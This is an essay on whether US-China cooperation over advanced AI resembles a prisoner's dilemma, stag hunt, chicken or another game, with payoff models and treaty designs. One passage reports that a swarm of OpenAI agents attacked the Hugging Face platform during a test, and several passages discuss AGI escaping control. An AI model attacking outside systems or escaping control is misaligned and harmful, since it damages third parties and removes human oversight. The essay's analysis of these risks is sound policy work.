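# Is international cooperation on advanced AI a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or another game?

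## The games and the rankings that separate them

International cooperation on advanced AI means agreement among states, especially the United States and China, on how fast to develop the most capable AI systems and with what safeguards. Much of the debate over whether such an agreement could last uses terms from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Some analysts think the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing ahead whatever the other does. Others describe a stag hunt, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Other games may also fit, and the choice matters because a treaty that suits one game can fail in another.

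The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay asking developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Trump refused the next day. He told reporters that the United States led China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation.

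Commentators disagree about which game fits, and they cannot all be right about the same decision. A Chinese-language commentary, World Journal's *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because neither country will slow down alone without a firm assurance that the other won't exploit the pause. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, also started with the prisoner's dilemma but decided that chicken, the game of two drivers on a collision course, was closer. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, had already argued in January for the stag hunt. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, wrote in November that mutual restraint is "the rational choice for each state", which cannot be true of a prisoner's dilemma played once.

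### Players, moves and payoffs

A game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. In the basic version, the players are two states. Treating a state as a single player is a simplification, since companies do most of the building. Each state can either restrain, which means developing AI at a pace that keeps safeguards in place, or race, which means speeding up by weakening those safeguards.

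*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. Such restraint need not be a ban, and Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. A state whose AI improves quickly is therefore not racing if its safeguards stay intact.

The states would usually be racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* defines it as "the ability to replace human cognitive labor". For strategic purposes, that includes most military as well as economic tasks. Superintelligence goes far beyond the human level. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2026) expects something close to it, with AI agents that are better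 than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster.

Two states each choose between two moves, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives the payoff to the state choosing the row, and the rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | R (both restrain) | S (the state restrains alone) |
| State races | T (the state races alone) | P (both race) |

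The letters come from the traditional names: reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. Each payoff covers everything the state's leaders care about in that outcome, including wealth, military security and the chance that AI escapes human control. If leaders take the risk of catastrophe seriously, the payoffs already include it, so it isn't a separate reason for the state not to race. For most purposes, the order of the four payoffs is enough. Numbers are necessary when a state is unsure what its rival will do and has to weigh one gamble against another.

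A best reply is the move that gives a player its highest payoff against a given move by the other. A state finds its best replies by comparing the two payoffs in each column: R with T if the rival restrains, and S with P if the rival races. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of moves that are best replies to each other, so neither side gains by changing its own move alone. An equilibrium need not be good for either side.

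In a prisoner's dilemma, each state ranks the outcomes T, R, P, S, from best to worst. Racing is the better choice against a restrained rival, because T beats R, and against a racing rival, because P beats S. Both states therefore race and receive P. Neither has made a mistake, yet both would have preferred R. Neither can reach R alone, since a state that switches to restraint while its rival races drops from P to S.

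### Six games

Changing the order of the letters changes the game. The table leaves out equilibria in which players choose their moves at random.

| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Equilibria | A story about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Both race | Each state would seize a lead over a restrained rival, so both cut safeguards and both regret it. |
| Stag hunt | R, T, P, S (T and P may tie) | Both restrain; both race | Each state thinks a reckless lead too dangerous to want, and races only for fear that the other will. |
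| Chicken | T, R, S, P | One races while the other restrains (either way round) | Each state hopes the other will back off, but would sooner come second than have both race into disaster. |
| Coordination with distributional conflict | Own rules, the rival's rules, no common rules | Both adopt one side's rules (either side's) | Both states want a single safety test for powerful models, and each wants its own test to be the standard. |
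| Harmony | R above T, and S above P | Both restrain | Each state stops its models from helping terrorists to make a pathogen, whatever the other does. |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | Both race | Each state prefers an open race to a joint slowdown, because it expects to win or thinks the danger small. |

Coordination with distributional conflict, which textbooks often call the battle of the sexes, does not fit the letters, because states choose between two sets of rules rather than between restraint and racing. Two comparisons, T with R and P with S, almost entirely distinguish the other five games. If T beats R and P beats S, racing is the best reply to whatever the other state does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the states prefer R to P or a deadlock if they prefer P to R. If R beats T but P still beats S, the game is a stag hunt. If T beats R but S beats P, it is chicken. If R beats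 T and S beats P, there is no dilemma.

Judged by these rankings, the case for the stag hunt is weaker than it first appears. Babic and Wong argue that cooperation between countries can yield more than working alone, and that a breakdown in communication breeds mistrust and dangerous mistakes. Even if both claims are true, they show only that R is better than P, which also holds in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken. A stag hunt needs R to be better than T, meaning that a state sure of its rival's restraint would turn down the chance to pull ahead.

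An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, has a similar gap. It argues that the closer the contest, the more sense a truce makes, because both powers then reach transformative AI at about the same time and the balance between them survives. That is a good reason to prefer a truce to a close race, but a state that races while its rival holds back is no longer in a close race. The argument puts R above T only if a lone lead endangers the state that holds it, for instance because the rival might attack before falling too far behind.

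The size of the prize and the danger of the technology bear more directly on T. The Cipher Brief's article disputes that any single threshold in AI confers a decisive or permanent advantage, and puts the American lead over China in frontier models at only two to three months. If rivals can copy each advance that quickly, racing alone wins little and T falls toward R. The danger of the technology can push T below R. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation would bring the highest growth but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. When he adds the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and proliferation, conditions for cooperation can appear.

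Kluth's case for chicken is based on the same danger. He borrows an image from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, in which two adversaries stand in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches, and either can raise the risk of a fire that would kill both. For AI, he writes, the crash could mean extinction. That makes P terrible, but chicken also requires S to be better than P, and here the analogy with drivers is weaker. Two drivers crash only if neither swerves, but one reckless AI developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If one racer is as likely to cause it as two, the state that holds back runs the same risk and also gives up its chance of winning. S is then worse than P, so the game is not chicken. It would then be a stag hunt if the danger outweighs the prize, and a prisoner's dilemma if it does not. Chicken fits only if two racers are much more dangerous than one. That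 is plausible, because each pushes the other to cut more corners, but it needs a separate argument.

"Assurance game" and "trust dilemma" usually name the same structure as "stag hunt", though usage varies slightly. In the parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau that Babic and Wong retell, hunters can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who goes for a rabbit gets the same meal whatever the others do, so T equals P. In an arms race, T is more naturally above P, since a racing state does better against a rival that holds back. "Assurance game" can also more loosely cover any game in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria and both sides prefer mutual restraint, even if T ranks below P. Following some economists, Babic and Wong also tie the stag hunt to a kind of good that many people can use at once but from which an owner can exclude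 others, as OpenAI excluded users in China. That is a property of AI models rather than a ranking of outcomes, and such goods could appear in any of the six games.

The two states may also be in several games at once, because the ranking depends on what they would be agreeing to. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) lists the agreements Amodei considers, which range from a ban on certain dangerous uses, through joint testing for acute risks and a global standards body, to a limit on the overall speed of development. On Amodei's account, the incentive to defect from a speed limit could be enormous, putting T well above R. But according to the World Journal commentary, a ban on using AI to make biological and chemical weapons could hold as a tacit understanding, which sounds like harmony or something near it.

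Countries that set up a standards body for AI must still decide whose standards it will adopt. Mint's *America versus China* notes that Beijing wants to shape global rules for AI, and urges the United States to lead the rule-making instead. This is a coordination game only if each government would rather live under the other's rules than under none, and wanting to write the rules does not show that it would.

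### Why a race does not identify the game

Mutual racing is consistent with several games, though much commentary infers a prisoner's dilemma from it. It is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, in the stag hunt, where each side races because it expects the other to, and in deadlock, where both sides prefer it to mutual restraint. It is not an equilibrium in chicken, but two states can still end up racing if each wrongly expects the other to back down. Only harmony fits mutual racing badly, and even there leaders might have misread their own interests.

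The two states may also rank the outcomes differently. Suppose one ranks them as in a prisoner's dilemma and the other as in a stag hunt. The first races whatever its rival does. The second would restrain itself if its rival did too, but it prefers mutual racing (P) to restraining alone (S), so it also races. An outside observer sees both racing and can't tell which is reluctant. Two reluctant states will also race if each wrongly believes the other is eager to race. Something like this may be happening. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American story of a race with China may rest on misconceptions about what China is trying to do, and that technology companies have spread it to win government contracts and lighter regulation.

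Statements are not much better evidence of a player's ranking than conduct. "Whoever wins AI wins" implies that T is above S, but that is true in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, chicken and deadlock, so it doesn't tell us which game is being played. Calls for restraint are also met with suspicion. Mint cites analysts at the data firm PitchBook who regard the AI companies' safety appeals as market tactics, and World Journal reports that Chinese officials dismissed the September proposal as a ploy by American AI giants to buy time. A state might say that because it wanted to race regardless, or because it would gladly slow down but did not believe the offer.

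To tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, we would need to see what a state does when it is confident that its rival is holding back. Neither Washington nor Beijing has been in that position over AGI, and no one has seen the outcomes that the letters stand for. When Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bomb, compared the nuclear powers to two scorpions in a bottle in 1953, both powers already knew what the bomb could do. Leaders who rank T against R today have to rely on forecasts of how long a lead would last, what it would be worth, and how likely a hurried AGI is to escape control.

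A player's ranking of the outcomes can change when its forecasts change. In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time. He changed his mind in 2026, after AI began to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

The evidence on how states rank these outcomes falls into four groups: formal models, experiments and role-play, surveys and official conduct, and the record of cooperation on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and the climate. A model can show which ranking follows from given assumptions about the prize and the danger. The other three groups provide indirect evidence about whether governments hold that ranking.

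## What each game predicts about successful institutions

A government that knew which game it was in would know roughly what kind of treaty to seek. Political scientists worked out this connection in the 1980s and early 1990s, with trade, arms control and telecommunications in mind. Arthur Stein drew the central distinction in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), which he reprinted with slight changes in his book *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990).

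Stein wanted to explain why self-interested states, with no world government above them, would give up deciding alone. He uses "regime" only for arrangements under which states decide jointly. An agreement that lets both sides build up arms at a set pace is a regime, but an arms race is not, even though each side's purchases depend on the other's. A treaty that set the pace of AI development without stopping it would therefore also be a regime.

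### Collaboration and coordination

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, so a state that has signed a treaty still gains by breaking it. Stein calls the remedy collaboration. A collaboration regime must define cheating, and each member must be able to spot it at once. Cartels have the same difficulty, because every producer gains by selling more than its quota. Stein's example is the International Coffee Agreement, a market-sharing deal with extensive provisions for enforcement.

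Coordination suits games that have more than one equilibrium and at least one outcome that everybody wants to avoid. The regime only has to settle on one of the equilibria. In international aviation, for instance, every flight control centre must have enough English speakers on duty to direct pilots who don't know the local language. No country gains by quietly dropping the rule, since its own airspace would become more dangerous. A state sometimes breaks with a coordination regime, but it does so openly, accepting a loss now in the hope of pushing the others toward an arrangement it prefers. A coordination regime therefore needs few inspectors, unlike a collaboration regime, which may be useless without them.

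Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned against treating every problem of international cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma, and showed that coordination problems can have very different properties. Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, applied the distinction to the design of institutions, arguing that multilateral institutions, which bring many states together under general rules, can solve coordination problems efficiently but not collaboration problems such as the prisoner's dilemma. One likely reason is that punishment works best when members can target the cheater, and a rule requiring them to treat all members alike makes that harder. If so, a global standards body for AI would be the wrong place to enforce a limit on training between the United States and China.

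The table extends this reasoning to all six games and to proposals for AI.

| Game | What the institution has to do | AI proposal that fits | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Detect cheating and punish it, over a long horizon | A verified cap on the computing power used to train a model | Secret training runs under a treaty that both sides still praise |
| Stag hunt | Convince each side that the other is willing to restrain | Outside evaluators inside AI companies, whose findings both governments see | Two reluctant states race, and each blames the other |
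| Chicken | Keep rivals in contact during a crisis and limit threats they can't withdraw | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Each side waits for the other to back off, and neither does |
| Coordination with distributional conflict | Pick one set of rules and make it acceptable to the side that gives way | Shared evaluation standards, with a share of AI's benefits as compensation | Rival standards and public walkouts |
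| Harmony | Little beyond exchanging information | Pooling methods for stopping models from helping terrorists | A state lets something through because it lacks the skill to stop it |
| Deadlock | Nothing, unless the ranking changes | None | Talks that never end, or a cap so high that it binds nobody |

### Prisoner's dilemma: penalties and shares

To see what a treaty has to change, suppose that each state values racing alone at 10, mutual restraint at 7, mutual racing at 3 and restraining itself alone at 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gains 3 by racing, whether its rival shows restraint (10 rather than 7) or races (3 rather than 0).

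Suppose a treaty imposes sanctions that reduce the payoff of any state that races against a restrained rival by 4. Racing alone is then worth 6, less than the 7 from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The sanctions must also be likely. If inspectors catch only half of all cheating, the expected penalty is 2, racing alone is worth 8, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. This is why proposals for a cap on training usually include some means of verification.

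The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed could help police such a cap only if the rival government can trust their reports. Evaluators who answer to an American company or to Washington may well make the company's models safer, but they give Beijing no way to check what the company is doing.

A state can also punish a cheater by going back to racing. As Martin notes, this threat can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if both players value the future highly and each believes the other would retaliate. Stein doubts that international politics often meets these conditions. The game would have to continue indefinitely, but states can disappear, and the stakes are usually so high that, without an agreement, fear of exploitation leads states to defect. AGI could be an extreme case. If the first state to build it gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough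 to impose its will on every rival, there might be no later round in which to punish that state.

Sharing the benefits of AI is another way to change the payoffs. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, introduced a set of studies that looked for simple strategies of this kind, which restructure a situation so that a mutually beneficial outcome becomes an equilibrium. If, in the original example, a state that pulls ahead must hand over 4 to a rival that held back, the payoff for racing alone falls to 6 and the payoff for restraining alone rises to 4. Restraint is then the better reply to either move, so the dilemma disappears, at least on paper. In practice, the winner would have to share after it had won, when the other state might no longer be able to force it to. The promise to share would therefore need its own enforcement, or some way of handing over the shares in advance.

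### Stag hunt: trust and common knowledge

Exchanging two of the numbers turns the game into a stag hunt, with mutual restraint worth 10 and racing alone 7. A state's best choice now depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p, restraining is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 7p + 3(1 − p). Restraint is better when p is above one half, the break-even probability known as the trust threshold. The job of an institution is to raise each side's confidence in the other's restraint above that threshold.

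Stein thinks that even this may not require a regime. If each state knows what the other prefers, both will converge on the outcome they like best, so at most they need a regime that supplies information. His example is extradition. In the nineteenth century, some states handed over fugitives on an informal assurance that other states would do the same. Others wanted a treaty first, and the treaties gave them only that assurance.

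This is probably too optimistic for AI. A state that judged each move by its worst result would still race, because its lowest payoff is 3 if it races and 0 if it holds back. Knowing the rival's preferences may not be enough either. Suppose Washington knows that Beijing would rather hold back, but thinks Beijing doubts American intentions. Washington then expects Beijing to race out of fear, and races too. The two governments need common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is willing to hold back, knows that the other knows it is willing too, and so on. A joint public commitment creates this more easily than private messages do.

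Promises of restraint are also hard to believe in any stag hunt where T is above P. A state that plans to race does better if its rival holds back (7) than if its rival races too (3), so it would also promise restraint. To reassure its rival, a state therefore has to do something that a racing state would be reluctant to do, such as letting the rival's experts watch a safety test.

### Chicken and the contest over rules

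Chicken fits both of Stein's categories. The rivals can coordinate on which of them gives way or collaborate on mutual restraint, which again needs safeguards against cheating.

The special danger in chicken is pre-emption, in which a state commits itself first to force its rival to yield. If both states do this, both get the disaster they most wanted to avoid. Institutions for chicken therefore discourage commitments that leaders can't undo, such as an automatic response to a cyberattack. They also keep the two sides talking, for example through an incident channel. If one country's AI agents accidentally broke into another's systems, the first government could use the channel to explain before the second retaliated.

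In a conflict over whose rules prevail, secret cheating isn't a concern, but one side has to accept the equilibrium it likes less. Stein imagines two cars reaching a crossroads together. A rule that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens prevents a crash but always favours the same driver, which he calls "coordination for the powerful". A rule that the car on the right goes first also prevents a crash, and favours each driver about half the time over many crossings.

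Governments choosing a common safety test for AI models have similar options. A dominant country can adopt its own test and leave the rest to follow. The parties might divide the work, using one country's test for cyberattacks and another's for biological weapons. They may settle on a focal point, an option so conspicuous that each side expects the other to choose it, such as a test that most developers already use. Or the side whose test is chosen can compensate the other, perhaps with access to advanced models.

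### Harmony and deadlock

Keohane's *After Hegemony* distinguishes harmony from cooperation. In harmony, each state's own policy already serves the others, so no state has to adjust. If that is true of stopping terrorists from making pathogens, a treaty against helping them would record what governments meant to do anyway. The treaty could look very successful without being evidence that the same governments would keep to a limit on AI training.

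Deadlock can arise when states care only about who is ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 7, 3 and 0, a state that counts only its lead over its rival gets 10 for racing alone and -10 for restraining alone. It gets zero whether both restrain or both race, so it has no reason to sign an agreement for mutual restraint. Stein writes that such states have nothing in common on which to build a regime.

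New knowledge can change how states rank the possible outcomes even when bargaining can't. Stein recounts that quarantine rules varied enormously until the mid-nineteenth century, and that states used them against commercial and political rivals. Governments gained a scientific basis for agreement when researchers discovered the microbe that causes cholera and learned that mosquitoes spread yellow fever. Research on how likely an AGI built in a hurry is to escape control might also give governments a basis for agreement, though it could instead persuade a government that the danger is small.

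### Two wrong prescriptions

Suppose two governments are in the prisoner's dilemma above but mistake it for a stag hunt. They promise to slow down and open a hotline, without arranging inspections. Friendly calls raise each side's confidence in the other from 30 to 90 percent. In a stag hunt with a trust threshold of one half, that would be enough to stop the race. Here it makes no difference, because a state gains 3 by racing at any level of confidence. If one government realizes this before the other, it races alone and the more trusting one gets 0. The hotline may still prevent a war over an accident, but it can't sustain the agreement.

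The opposite mistake is to demand heavy inspection where reassurance would be enough. Suppose the game is a stag hunt, with mutual restraint worth 10 and racing alone worth 7, and one government insists on inspectors in every data centre. The inspectors might see military projects or find a way to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. If this exposure lowers the value of mutual restraint by 4 for each side, it falls to 6, below the 7 from racing alone, and the treaty has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The other government may refuse for that reason, and its refusal will look like proof that it meant to cheat.

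Some inspection can be useful in a stag hunt, but it only needs to raise confidence past the threshold, which is far below near-certainty. With the payoffs used here, a state that trusts a cheat gets 0 instead of 3, while two states that needlessly fail to agree get 3 each instead of 10. Different payoffs could change which mistake is worse. A leader who expects to be at a rival's mercy after restraining alone would rate that outcome far below 0, and would reasonably ask for more inspection.

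### Problems that mix the games

The most serious objection to matching institutions to games is that real problems rarely fit a single game. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that states typically have to bargain over which deal to adopt and then enforce it. A cap on AI training would pose both problems. The United States and China would have to agree on where to set the cap, which is a distributional conflict, and each could then gain by secretly exceeding it.

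Applying the scheme to each clause of an agreement, rather than to the whole, partly answers this objection. Negotiators can ask whether a state would gain by secretly breaking a given clause. It probably would not if the clause only sets the format in which developers report test results. But if a failed test blocks a model's release, a developer or its government has a reason to fake the result, so that clause needs inspectors. Aggarwal and Dupont similarly defend games with two players and two moves in *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*, arguing that such games may oversimplify real cases but can bring out the basic structure of a problem.

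The reply is only partial because the problems of enforcement and distribution affect each other. Fearon argues that a long horizon makes a deal easier to enforce, since cheaters have more to lose, but also makes states bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for years. Negotiators who solve the enforcement problem may therefore make the distributional one worse.

A problem can also change type after the institution is in place. Stein describes how countries long divided radio frequencies by a kind of squatters' rights. Each country registered the wavelengths it had claimed, and others mostly avoided them. As the number of states grew and the airwaves filled up, some latecomers came to prefer interference to staying off the air, and they demanded planned allocation instead. A safety standard written by the countries that lead in AI today could meet the same resistance from countries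 that catch up later.

Finally, the two states may have different preferences. When one would cheat whatever its rival did and the other would hold back if it felt safe, Stein expects a regime with unequal terms that binds the first and reassures the second. Such terms would be hard to negotiate over AI, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to agree to be treated as the state that needs watching. They would probably have to accept identical obligations, and the more trustworthy side would undergo inspections needed only because of its rival's conduct.

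## One-shot models: the prize for being first against the cost of catastrophe

The payoffs of 10, 7, 3 and 0 in the treaty examples were only illustrations. A formal model can derive a state's payoffs from assumptions about how much the first AGI is worth and how dangerous it is to build one in a hurry. In the simplest models, called one-shot models, each state chooses once, without knowing its rival's choice. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built such a model at RAND. It has four inputs, and most of the dispute over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt is about their values.

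### The RAND model

Two countries are developing AGI. Each either restrains itself by following a baseline strategy or races by following an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first, and it receives A, which includes wealth, influence over standards and military advantage. The other receives B, the value of using an AGI that someone else developed. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both suffer an expected loss of c, the catastrophe cost, from dangers such as uncontrolled AGI, new weapons of mass destruction or war between great powers.

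Under mutual restraint, each state has an even chance of A or B and bears no catastrophe cost, so R is the average of A and B. If both race, the odds are the same but each loses c, so P = R − c. A state that races alone comes first with probability 1 − x, and it also bears c. Subtracting R from its payoff T leaves

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

The first part of this expression is the gain from racing alone, g. It equals the extra probability of being first (0.5 − x) times the difference that being first makes (A − B). In terms of g, T = R + g − c and S = R − g − c.

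A player that races against a restrained rival therefore gains g and loses c. Against a racing rival, it also gains g, since P − S = g, but loses nothing more, because the rival's racing has already imposed c on both. So racing is always the better reply to racing. If g exceeds c, racing is also the better reply to restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds g, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

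Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2. Racing alone raises a state's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, and being first is worth 8 more than being second, so g = 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The table gives the payoffs for a small and a large catastrophe cost.

| Outcome for the state | Formula | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7.4 | 4.4 |
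| It restrains alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Both race (P) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 2 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c = 1 (T > R > P > S) and a stag hunt when c = 4 (R > T > P > S).

A state that races gains g whatever its rival does, but adds the cost c only if the rival would have restrained. If it thinks its rival will restrain with probability p, racing is worth g − pc more than restraining. Restraint is therefore better when p is above g/c, which is the trust threshold in the stag hunt. With g = 2.4 and c = 4, the threshold is 60 percent. With c = 1, g/c is 2.4, so racing is better whatever the probability.

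g depends on how much safeguards reduce a state's chance of winning, as well as on the size of the prize. If safeguards slowed a state so little that it kept a 40 percent chance of beating a racing rival, g would be 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, and the game would be a stag hunt even with c = 1. Research that reduced the delay from safeguards could therefore change the game even if states feared AGI no more and wanted to win no less.

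### A cost that falls all at once

Abraham and colleagues assume that both states bear the full cost c as soon as either one races. Racing in response therefore adds no risk, and even if c were 1,000, a state facing a racer would gain 2.4 by joining in. Mutual racing is thus an equilibrium at every level of danger, and fear of catastrophe can't end a race unless each side also expects the other to stop. If a second racer added danger, joining in would be less attractive and the game could be chicken, which the model's assumption rules out.

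The assumption also means that both states bear the full catastrophe cost even if a restrained state reaches AGI first with its safeguards in place, which it has a 20 percent chance of doing in the worked example. This makes sense if the catastrophe is a war provoked by the race, but less sense if it is an AGI that escapes control because its makers hurried.

Suppose instead that both states bear c only if a racing state builds AGI first. The expected cost is 0.8c with one racer and c with two. Racing against a restrained rival is then better than restraint only if c is below 3, and racing against a racing rival is better only if c is below 12. Between 3 and 12, the game is a stag hunt. Above 12, it is harmony, because even if its rival races, a state would rather keep the one-in-five chance of a safe AGI than join the race. Whether a state has to race if its rival does therefore depends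 on how the danger arises.

### The case for a decisive prize

Supporters of racing usually think that A − B is enormous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct and then dispute the case for racing, which they say rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it gives a state a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or probably will.

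The size of the prize depends most on the second assumption. AGI could automate most or all labour, and large groups of AGI systems could speed up research and economic growth. If they also speed up AI research, each advance hastens the next, and a small lead might become a large one before anyone could catch up. Economic and technological superiority would then turn into military superiority. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival will be at stake. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the same narrative, in which whoever reaches something like AGI wins.

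Abraham and colleagues require B to be positive, because the state that comes second still benefits from using AGI. Someone who expects the loser to be at the winner's mercy would set B far below zero. If B is −30 and A is still 10, then g = 0.3 × 40 = 12. A catastrophe cost (c) of 4 then no longer produces a stag hunt, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma until c exceeds 12.

Supporters of racing also have reasons to think c is small. One is that researchers may need more capable models, both to study how to control them and to help with that research. Slowing down would then delay safety work too, and provide little extra protection. Another is that AGI could cure diseases and raise living standards, so everyone would gain by having it sooner. If that gain exceeded c, both states would prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, and the game would be deadlock.

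Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, gave a different reason for rejecting an agreement with China: "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). This would be a good reason to race in a stag hunt too. In the game with c = 4, a state less than 60 percent confident that its rival will show restraint should race, even though it would prefer mutual restraint to a lone lead. Sacks's warning against handing China "the whole ball game" implies a large A − B, but he could still fear a catastrophe more.

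### The Manhattan Trap

Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as independent, which they list as a limitation of their model. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the two are closely linked. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and conclude that a race to build it would then be ruinous. Their title refers to proposals for an American AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A US congressional commission recommended such a programme in 2024.

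"The Manhattan Trap" argues that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage only if it increased military power too quickly for rivals to match it or interfere, and if it left nuclear powers unable to credibly threaten retaliation. Both conditions also make racing more dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before that happens. Very rapid progress leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a system that can overwhelm foreign armies can also overwhelm its makers. Even a system under control would give a few people a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, so an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy that racing was supposed to protect.

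Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which a racing state might avoid war, and reject them all. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The state might hide the project, but that is unlikely given the data centres and energy involved. Or its rivals might not attack because they expect to win the race themselves, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

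One analysis concludes that the game is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In its illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. The state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even weak verification could be enough to justify restraint.

Linking the prize to the danger isn't enough to produce this result. In the RAND model, multiplying both A − B and c by ten leaves the game and the trust threshold unchanged. Katzke and Futerman's argument requires the danger to grow faster than the prize, and Root's model gives some reason to doubt this. Before he brought in the cumulative risks of catastrophe, he added destabilizing "wonder weapons" to his prisoner's dilemma, which strengthened the incentive to compete. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes also strengthened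 it.

Katzke and Futerman's better argument is about what states want. They assume defensive realism, the theory that states mainly seek to survive rather than to dominate. They also assume a stricter agreement than the one in the RAND model, where states that show restraint still build AGI, but carefully, and one of them gets there first. Under Katzke and Futerman's agreement, nobody builds superintelligence, so a state that trusts the others to comply has no need to fear coming second and would cheat only if it wanted to dominate.

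Suppose that c = 1 and a state values a world without superintelligence at 9.5, nearly as much as the 10 from coming first. If its rival obeys a ban, a state that breaks it is sure to be first and gets 10 − 1 = 9. It would rather keep the ban, so the game is a stag hunt, although an agreement to build AGI carefully was a prisoner's dilemma with the same A, B and c. A more ambitious state, whose leaders want to win and not just to avoid losing, might value that world at only 6 and would then break the ban.

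Even a state that wants only to survive may need to be very sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. The United States regards a Chinese superintelligence as just as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Verification can be "far from perfect", as Katzke and Futerman claim, only if the chance of losing control is much higher than in this example. If that chance were 60 percent, the United States would need to be just over 40 percent sure that China would hold back.

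The danger to democracy also adds less to the case for a stag hunt, which rests mainly on the dangers of war and loss of control. The payoffs are those of a state's leaders, who may not object to a concentration of power if they expect to control the system. China's leaders would also have no liberal democracy to lose.

### Doubts about the prize

Another argument for the stag hunt is that the winner may not take all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first state to reach AGI could completely dominate the others. If the winner lacked a decisive advantage, they point out, the losers could at least resist domination together and might eventually catch up. Katzke and Futerman's two conditions suggest how they could catch up. If progress is gradual, rivals can build their own systems before the leader pulls away. They might also steal the leader's model weights. The Cipher Brief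 puts the United States two or three months ahead, a lead that would be decisive only if AI improved enormously in that time.

In the RAND model, all this raises B. If coming second is worth 7 rather than 2, g falls to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The game is then only just a stag hunt even with c = 1, and the trust threshold is 90 percent.

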